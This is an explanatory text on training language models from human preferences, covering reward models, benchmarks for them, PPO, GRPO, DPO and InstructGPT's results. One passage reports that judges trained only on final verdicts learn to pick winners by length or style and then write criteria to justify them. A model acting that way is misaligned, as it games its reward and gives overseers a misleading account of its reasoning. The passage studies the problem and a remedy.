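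A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the reward model the policy's internal vectors as additional input and updating its last layers throughout reinforcement learning. The updates need no new human labels because each training pair consists of the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers, the win rate rose by 5.2% to 8.0%. But because the updates rely on the reward model's own ranking, they can widen the gaps between scores without correcting errors in the ranking.

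### Reward models that write a verdict

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds. An answer-only judge reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". It learns by supervised fine-tuning on the correct letter. A thinking judge writes its reasoning before the letter.

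A thinking judge can be trained without examples of good reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They sampled eight written judgments of each pair and rewarded those that ended in the correct letter.

In a test on pairs of short stories, a judge with 4 billion parameters chose correctly 60.0% of the time before training. Training it to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The "correct" answers came from another language model, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time, so these figures measure agreement with people only indirectly. Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size, although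 they were often worse for training a policy.

Pairwise judges need more computation than reward models that give each answer a single score. Like the Google researchers, Raychev and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and discarded pairs whose verdicts canceled out. Comparing nine answers this way takes 72 judgments, each of which may include a long piece of reasoning, while a reward model needs nine short calculations.

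*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's written reasoning can be misleading about why one answer won. The paper studies judges that write a rubric (a list of criteria for the pair), decide which answer is better on each criterion or call a tie, and then give an overall verdict. If the training reward depends only on that verdict, a judge can pick a winner by its length or style and then fill in the criteria to match.

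The measurements fit this account. Training a judge only to give the correct overall verdict raised its accuracy on those verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the individual criteria that explain them from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a reward for the individual criteria. A separate small model, the probe, compares the two answers on one criterion at a time. Its input leaves out the other criteria and the overall verdict, so they cannot influence its judgment. The judge earns a reward equal to the share of criteria on which it matches the probe. Suppose the judge favors answer A on all four criteria, while the probe favors A on two, favors B on one and finds a tie on the other. The added reward is then only 0.5, even if A is the correct overall choice. A second training signal favors the parts of a judgment that become more probable when a high-quality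 reference rubric is added to the model's input.

STEP-GRM was right on 65.8% of criteria and 76.7% of overall verdicts. Without the probe's reward, accuracy on the criteria fell back to 56.5%. The explanations therefore improved much more than the verdicts, which gained less than 2 points over training on verdicts alone. The criterion figures depend on another language model, which turned people's written feedback into the reference judgments.

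### Checklists for instruction following

For instruction following, the request itself supplies many of the criteria. A user who asks for an apology in Spanish, in three sentences, without the word "delay", has set three constraints that a judge can check separately. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, describe the usual way to turn such checks into a score. A language model breaks the request into a checklist of n constraints, and a judge marks each one as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the average:

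r = (1/n) × (j_1 + j_2 + … + j_n)

An answer that satisfies two of the three constraints scores 0.67. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has a fixed meaning and shows where the answer fell short. Short programs can check some constraints exactly, such as the number of sentences, so a language model needs to check only the rest.

The average gives every constraint equal weight. An apology in English and one with a fourth sentence would both score 0.67, though most users would mind the wrong language more. Marking each constraint 0 or 1 also doesn't show how badly an answer missed it. The checklist covers only what the request states, so a dull or tactless apology can score 1.

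Wen and colleagues built a test for judges that avoided the problem of weighting constraints against each other. They counted one answer as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more.

### Learning to tell models apart

The methods so far depend on labeled comparisons, which are expensive. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which trains a reward model to recognize whether two answers came from the same policy. Like next-token prediction for language models, this task can use unlabeled text.

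POLAR takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs one number. Each pretraining example used two language models picked at random. The first wrote two continuations of a text, which served as the reference and the matching candidate. The second wrote one continuation of the same text, which served as the mismatch. Training used the Bradley-Terry loss to score the match above the mismatch. No person had to judge the continuations, which made it possible to generate 3.6 trillion tokens of examples from 184 language models and training checkpoints.

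After pretraining, a high score means only that the candidate resembles the reference. Fine-tuning then links resemblance to quality, using annotators' rankings of three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, while a fine-tuning run took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

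On a test of human preferences, this version of POLAR was right 81.0% of the time for science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. The test favored POLAR because models were given the best answer as a reference and had to choose the better of the next two, the same task used in POLAR's fine-tuning. The other reward models could also receive the reference, but they had not been trained to use it. Versions of POLAR without the pretraining did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the test's format.

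The benefit of pretraining is clearer in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues used several reward models to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions, and tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Instruction following | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.7 | 56.5 |
| Standard design, same human rankings | 68.3 | 59.7 |
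| With a reference answer, no pretraining | 68.3 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 73.3 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 5 points on instruction following. The reference answer added nothing on instruction following at this size, but it added about 4 points with a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the overall average unchanged at 56.4, so the gains did not come just from having good answers to copy.

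POLAR needs a reference answer for every training prompt, so it still requires some of the labeling work that pretraining was supposed to avoid. It also assumes that good answers resemble the reference. That assumption is reasonable for a physics problem but more doubtful for a story, since two excellent stories may have little in common.

### How researchers test reward models

InstructGPT's accuracy figures are based on its own labelers' choices, so they cannot be compared with those of other reward models. Public benchmarks test every reward model on the same prompts and answers. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and leading models now score above 90% on it.

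RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, is harder. Each of its main tasks has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus (whether an answer stays on topic). For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", programs checked which answers complied.

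A sixth category, called ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.4 and "brown" 1.1. The order is correct, but red scores 0.6 above green, while green scores only 0.3 above brown. Training a policy on these scores would push it more strongly toward always saying "red" than toward avoiding wrong answers.

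Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The highest average that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a standard reward model that outputs one number and was trained on the 26 million filtered comparisons described earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 79.5 as a judge. The Skywork model scored 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions, where most of the other leading models scored between 35 and 55.

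Rankings can also change with the benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that outputs a single number. The older model led by 93.8 to 87.2 on the original RewardBench, but STEP-GRM led by 75.7 to 67.3 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a polished style can outweigh the content. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had optimized for the original RewardBench, which may explain some of the older model's lead there.

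The most demanding test for instruction following is IF-RewardBench, from March 2026. Wen and colleagues collected 842 requests with an average of five constraints each, including constraints from earlier in a conversation or from a developer's standing instructions. Judges must rank about seven answers to each request. The same language model wrote all the answers to a given request, so they differ little in style, and a judge has to notice which constraints each one breaks. People checked the constraints that programs could not check.

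The score is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that is mostly reversed. General language models were tested in two ways, by marking a checklist and by choosing the better answer overall. The specialized reward models could only be tested the second way.

| Judge | With a checklist | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | Not tested |
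| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | Not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Not applicable | 0.133 |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | Not applicable | 0.072 |

The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 was still the best of the specialized reward models here, but it scored only 0.133, meaning it put roughly 57% of pairs in the right order. The specialized generative models did no better, so writing out a verdict did not help by itself. A plausible explanation is that both kinds learned mostly from general preferences, in which tone, detail and accuracy usually matter more than whether an answer has exactly three sentences.

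Every general model tested both with and without the checklist scored higher with it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained most, rising from 0.054 to 0.238. The judges' main weakness was still missed violations, as they were much better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at detecting one it broke. They also had more trouble with constraints on style or social situation than with those on numbers and format. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its checklist score from 0.422 to 0.284, while taking a majority vote over five attempts raised it to 0.484. Answers from stronger language models were harder for all the judges to rank, probably because those answers were better and more alike.

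## Optimizing the language model against the reward model

OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT's policy on the reward model's scores. Simpler methods have since become common, and some of them need neither a reward model nor new answers from the policy.

### One training step with PPO

A step begins with a random customer prompt. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model gives the finished answer one score. The score then goes into a penalized reward:

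R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The terms π(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the whole answer. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. If the policy writes 100 tokens and makes each of them, on average, 1.35 times as probable as the reference model does, each token contributes ln 1.35 ≈ 0.3, and the log-ratio for the answer is 30. With a reward model score of 1.5 and a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the penalized reward is 1.5 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.9. A plainer answer with a score of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 5 would have a higher penalized reward, 1.2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.1.

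The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single answer, the log-ratio is negative if the policy makes that answer less likely than the reference model does, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty serves two purposes. It keeps answers close to the text on which the reward model was trained, and it keeps them varied, so the policy continues to try alternatives. A policy that always gives the same answer has a large KL divergence and is therefore penalized. The penalty does not guarantee that a higher score means a better answer.

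A penalized reward of 0.9 is good for a prompt that usually gets 0.4 but poor for one that usually gets 2. PPO therefore trains a value function, another language model that takes the prompt and the answer so far and outputs a number predicting the remaining reward. A token's advantage measures how much higher the reward after that token was than the value function had predicted.

Suppose the value function predicts 0.5 halfway through an answer, and the next token starts a false claim that lowers the prediction to 0.2. Based on this change alone, the token's advantage is −0.3 minus the KL penalty that PPO applies to that token. The reward model scores the answer only after the last token.

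The predictions can be wrong, so PPO also counts the changes at later tokens, using generalized advantage estimation. The weight of these changes shrinks by a factor of λ with each token. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so a change ten tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. With λ = 0, the advantage would depend entirely on the next prediction, and with λ = 1, it would be the reward that followed minus the prediction before the token.

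Finally, PPO changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the changing policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT's clip ratio, ε, was 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rising once its probability reaches 0.12. For a token with a negative advantage, there is no further gain from pushing the probability below 0.08. The clip removes the incentive for larger changes but does not forbid them, since updates for other tokens alter the same parameters.

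Clipping is useful because the advantages are computed on answers from a slightly older policy and become less accurate as the policy moves. After PPO uses a batch of answers, it discards them and generates new ones with the updated policy. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

### InstructGPT's settings

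Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt. They split each of the 500 batches of 512 answers into eight parts of 64 and made one PPO update on each part, for 4,000 updates in total. More training did not help the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The researchers tested batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on that model, and human evaluations favored 512. Minibatches of 32 answers worked slightly better than minibatches of 64, but the larger ones made better use of the GPUs. A KL coefficient of 0 or 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

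Later work suggests that some of these details determine whether PPO improves on the supervised model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on programming problems, rewarding programs that passed all the tests. The supervised model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts, and PPO with batches of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch to a common mean and spread brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On a dialogue task, the same three changes raised an automatic score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so a poor PPO setup can go unnoticed on easier tasks.

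InstructGPT's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had a narrow usable range. For the two smaller models, every run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged unless the researchers mixed in pretraining text. They did this in the final models, mainly to protect other abilities. They were able to try only two learning rates for the 175-billion-parameter model, so the largest model was the least carefully tuned.

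The value function started as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned to judge finished answers. It had 6 billion parameters for every policy size, which made policies easier to compare and saved a lot of computation. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project, the value function shared parameters with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that separate networks reached a higher reward, though they needed more memory. With shared parameters, early updates to the value function can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

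InstructGPT involved two kinds of supervised model, one of which was the SFT baseline that Ouyang and colleagues later compared with InstructGPT. They trained this baseline for 16 epochs. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, but the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, so they used the reward model to choose the final version. The loss and the ratings probably diverged because the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the labelers' exact wording. Repeated training makes a model overconfident about wording, which raises the loss even while its answers improve.

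PPO started from models that had only two epochs of supervised training, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text. The 10% mix looked best, although the choice made little difference. The starting models also served as the reference in the KL penalty, so π_SFT in the formula is not the SFT baseline in InstructGPT's results.

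### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

A reward model can improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so an arbitrary zero point or scale doesn't affect which answer is kept.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 6.6 nats for n = 2,048, the largest n that Stiennon and colleagues tried. Their PPO policies ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. When PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model.

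Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used best-of-16 with a supervised model and a reward model of 13 billion parameters each. This raised the average score on tests with long answers by 5.8 points, but it requires generating and scoring 16 answers for every user request.

Rejection sampling, as most developers now use the term, moves the extra computation into training. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, the reward model selects the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce similar answers. This is simple and stable, but the model doesn't learn from the rejected answers because the fine-tuning data excludes them.

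### Reinforcement learning without a value function

PPO training uses four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that PPO and related algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit updates. They all multiply the direction of parameter change that would make an answer more likely by a number representing how good the answer was.

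REINFORCE is the simplest of them. It can treat a whole answer as one action and use the answer's reward, minus a baseline, as the advantage. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. For the best answer, that average is 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. The second answer's advantage is 0, and the last two each have an advantage of −0.67. The update makes the best answer more likely and the two weakest less likely.

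GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each answer's reward. That average is 1 here, so the advantages are 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, each 3/4 of its RLOO value. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

Both methods save the memory a value function would take. Subtracting a group average also removes the arbitrary constant a reward model can add to every score for a prompt, whereas PPO's value function has to learn it. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) therefore recommends GRPO when rewards are comparable within a prompt.

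The drawback is coarser feedback. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false last sentence also lowers the advantage of a sound opening paragraph. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is rare with a learned score but common with a pass-or-fail check.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the reward model as well. It relies on a mathematical fact about the KL-penalized objective, which is to find the policy π whose answers have the highest average of

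r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π_ref is the reference model. Since r = β ln exp(r/β), the expression equals

−β ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product in the denominator is the reference probability, increased for answers with high rewards. These products do not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

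π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the average that RLHF maximizes is β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The formula for π* is also why a 60% majority could become a 98% probability in the earlier two-answer example.

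Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, and writing w for the preferred answer and l for the other, gives the DPO loss:

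loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The only models in this loss are the policy and the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and lowered the log-probability of the other answer by 5. The scaled difference is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. The reward model's scores in the earlier example, 1.2 and 0.4, also differ by 0.8, so the predicted probability (0.69) and the loss (0.37) are the same.

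DPO is therefore supervised training on comparisons. It does not require generating answers during training, which is the slow part of PPO, and it does not train a value function.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the other's fell by 10, the loss would again be 0.37. The lost probability has to go to other texts, and the comparison contains no information about whether those texts are any good.

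Xu and colleagues show how DPO and PPO can differ, using an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only comparison in the data favors the first answer over the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO cannot arrive at that policy, because the KL penalty for producing the third answer would be infinite.

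They also prove that every policy PPO could reach with a fully optimized reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Training with DPO may not lead to those extra policies, because real language models give every text some probability and DPO moves in small steps from the reference model. Still, in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data.

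*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) adds that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution. PPO instead applies the KL penalty to every answer the model generates during training, including answers unlike any in the comparison data.

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. Identity preference optimization aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, so widening the gap past that target no longer lowers the loss. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. SimPO drops the reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length to counter a preference for long answers. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

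### PPO against DPO

In the original DPO experiment on Reddit summaries, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%, with GPT-4 as judge, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Two later studies, both from 2024, compared the methods more broadly and favored PPO.

Ivison and colleagues used tighter controls, starting both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter supervised model and giving them the same labeled comparisons, from five datasets used one at a time. PPO's reward model was also the same size and learned from the same comparisons. The methods still used different amounts of computation, and PPO trained on additional answers that the policy generated. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

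| Source of comparisons | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Instruction following, DPO | Instruction following, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

PPO was ahead by an average of 0.7 points, which was small but statistically significant. The two were practically equal on instruction following. The choice of data mattered much more, since scores for the DPO models alone ranged from 54.7 to 61.0. With either method, training on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on answers, lowered the average score below the 56.8 of the supervised starting model.

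PPO outperformed DPO most clearly in coding, where it scored higher on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, with which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. In truthfulness, PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO.

The results also varied with the starting model. Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO's overall lead was again small, at 64.9 to 64.1, but its lead on instruction following was larger, at 56.0 to 50.4.

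Xu and colleagues found larger differences. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. PPO's answers won in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Their PPO included the three improvements described above, which may partly explain why it did better than in earlier comparisons.

Their most striking result came from competitive programming with the 34-billion-parameter code model. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. The zero score suggests that the DPO training run broke down, so it is better evidence of DPO's fragility than of how a well-tuned DPO model would perform.

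### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss functions and their training data. PPO is online, meaning it trains on the current policy's own answers, while standard DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same.

Raheja and Pochhi present a theorem by Song and colleagues that gives a reason to expect an advantage from online training. It concerns coverage, which is how well the training data represent the answers a policy might produce. To be sure of reaching the best policy, DPO needs data that cover the answers of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best policy. But PPO's new answers are scored by a reward model trained on the same limited human comparisons, so the model's errors can cancel some of the benefit.

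Xu and colleagues used comparisons that favor safe answers to test the effect of the data. Starting from the same supervised model, the model trained with PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the one trained with DPO 55.4%. DPO's figure rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe answers to make it resemble the data more closely.

They then used iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and another round of DPO follows. After three rounds, 99.9% of the answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's.

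On the dialogue task, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 on a separate reward model that was not used in training. Training on fresh answers therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss function. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO still beat iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

On programming problems, DPO did worse than supervised training alone even when it used fresh answers from the model. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after supervised training, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Both DPO and PPO learned from test results, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the difference. But the two methods differed in their training data as well as their loss functions. When none of the model's five programs for a problem worked, the researchers gave iterative DPO a correct solution from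 the dataset, which the model had not written. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did no better than supervised training.

Newer methods vary in how much they train on answers from the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy writes several answers to a prompt at every step. A reward model scores them, and the DPO loss treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Unlike standard DPO, this method needs a reward model, but it still avoids a value function.

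*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies semi-online DPO, in which developers update the copy of the model that writes the answers only every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and moves closer to offline as s increases. Less frequent updates can make training more efficient because developers can generate answers in large batches while training continues.

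*Humanline* (2025) runs GRPO offline by treating the two answers in an existing comparison as a group of two. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to existing comparisons and measures the KL penalty on fresh answers, so it needs no reward model.

No method is best in every case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a theoretical case in which online DPO beats both offline DPO and standard RLHF with a separate reward model.

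Which algorithm performs best can also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO and three versions of GRPO under identical conditions at several model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points, although earlier theoretical work described the two methods as equivalent. The ranking reversed between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. An earlier benchmark of 17 algorithms used 3,500 training runs but only one model size, so it could not have detected such a reversal. For the same reason, PPO's narrow lead at 13 billion parameters in 2024 is weak evidence about which method would do better in a much smaller or larger model.

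## What InstructGPT achieved and where it failed

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. A model's win rate was how often labelers preferred its answer to one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The researchers chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group, which left room for other models to score clearly above or below it. Labelers also rated every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, as in the training data.

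These prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT, so the researchers ran a second evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that steered it toward answering. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

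### The order of gains

Plain GPT-3 did worst. The prefix improved it a lot, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations did better still, and PPO did best. Mixing pretraining text into PPO hardly changed labelers' preferences. The table gives the win rate of the largest InstructGPT model against each alternative of the same size, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Alternative | InstructGPT's win rate |
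|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% |

The last two intervals overlap, so these figures alone do not show that demonstrations beat a good prompt. That part of the ordering comes from the models' win rates against the SFT baseline. The results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, though slightly weaker for the larger InstructGPT models. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

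In labelers' yes-or-no judgments, InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, met explicit constraints (such as a two-paragraph limit) more often, and wrote more answers that would suit a customer assistant. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, an answer should use only information from the prompt. Labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers to such tasks and 41% of GPT-3's.

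### Why the public instruction datasets fell short

The FLAN and T0 datasets also consist of written instructions with answers, so they might have been a cheap substitute for labelers. Ouyang and colleagues gave them a reasonably fair test. They sampled a million of T0's 96 million examples to roughly match FLAN's 1.2 million. They then trained models on each dataset with two learning rates and used the reward model to choose the best version of each. The FLAN model's reward leveled off after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that more of the same data would not have helped.

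The FLAN and T0 models both beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the prefix. Against the SFT model, however, FLAN won only 30% of comparisons and T0 only 27%.

The main reason is probably the task mismatch mentioned earlier. The public collections lack variety and favor tasks that software can score, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, such as a story about a bear that befriends a seal. But the SFT model also had an advantage, because some of its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of training on realistic requests than for any general defect in FLAN or T0. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would use both kinds of data.

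### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The researchers also ran automatic safety tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Since "I have no comment" counts as a true answer, the benchmark also records how many answers are both true and informative. RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings for a model to complete, and a program called Perspective API scores the completions for toxicity. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs test for bias with pairs of nearly identical sentences.

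| Measure (175-billion-parameter models) | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Winogender, entropy in bits | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
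| CrowS-Pairs, entropy in bits | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the reported size of the gain varies. The share of answers that were true and informative nearly tripled in this table, where specially trained language models graded the answers. The paper's introduction reports about a twofold increase, while its results section describes the improvement in human evaluations as "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was an exception, doing slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

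The SFT column shows that demonstrations made the model avoid falsehoods but did little to make it informative, since nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. Almost all of the increase in answers that were both true and informative came from the later training.

InstructGPT's toxicity relative to GPT-3 depended on the instruction. By default, it was no less toxic. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and when asked for "maximally biased and offensive language" it was considerably more toxic. Both differences are consistent with InstructGPT following instructions better, including harmful ones. Human ratings confirmed the default and respectful results. Labelers also rated the SFT model the least toxic of the three, but they liked its continuations least and found them the least plausible. On ordinary customer prompts, both GPT-3 and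 InstructGPT rarely produced sexual, violent or abusive content, and OpenAI found no significant difference between them.

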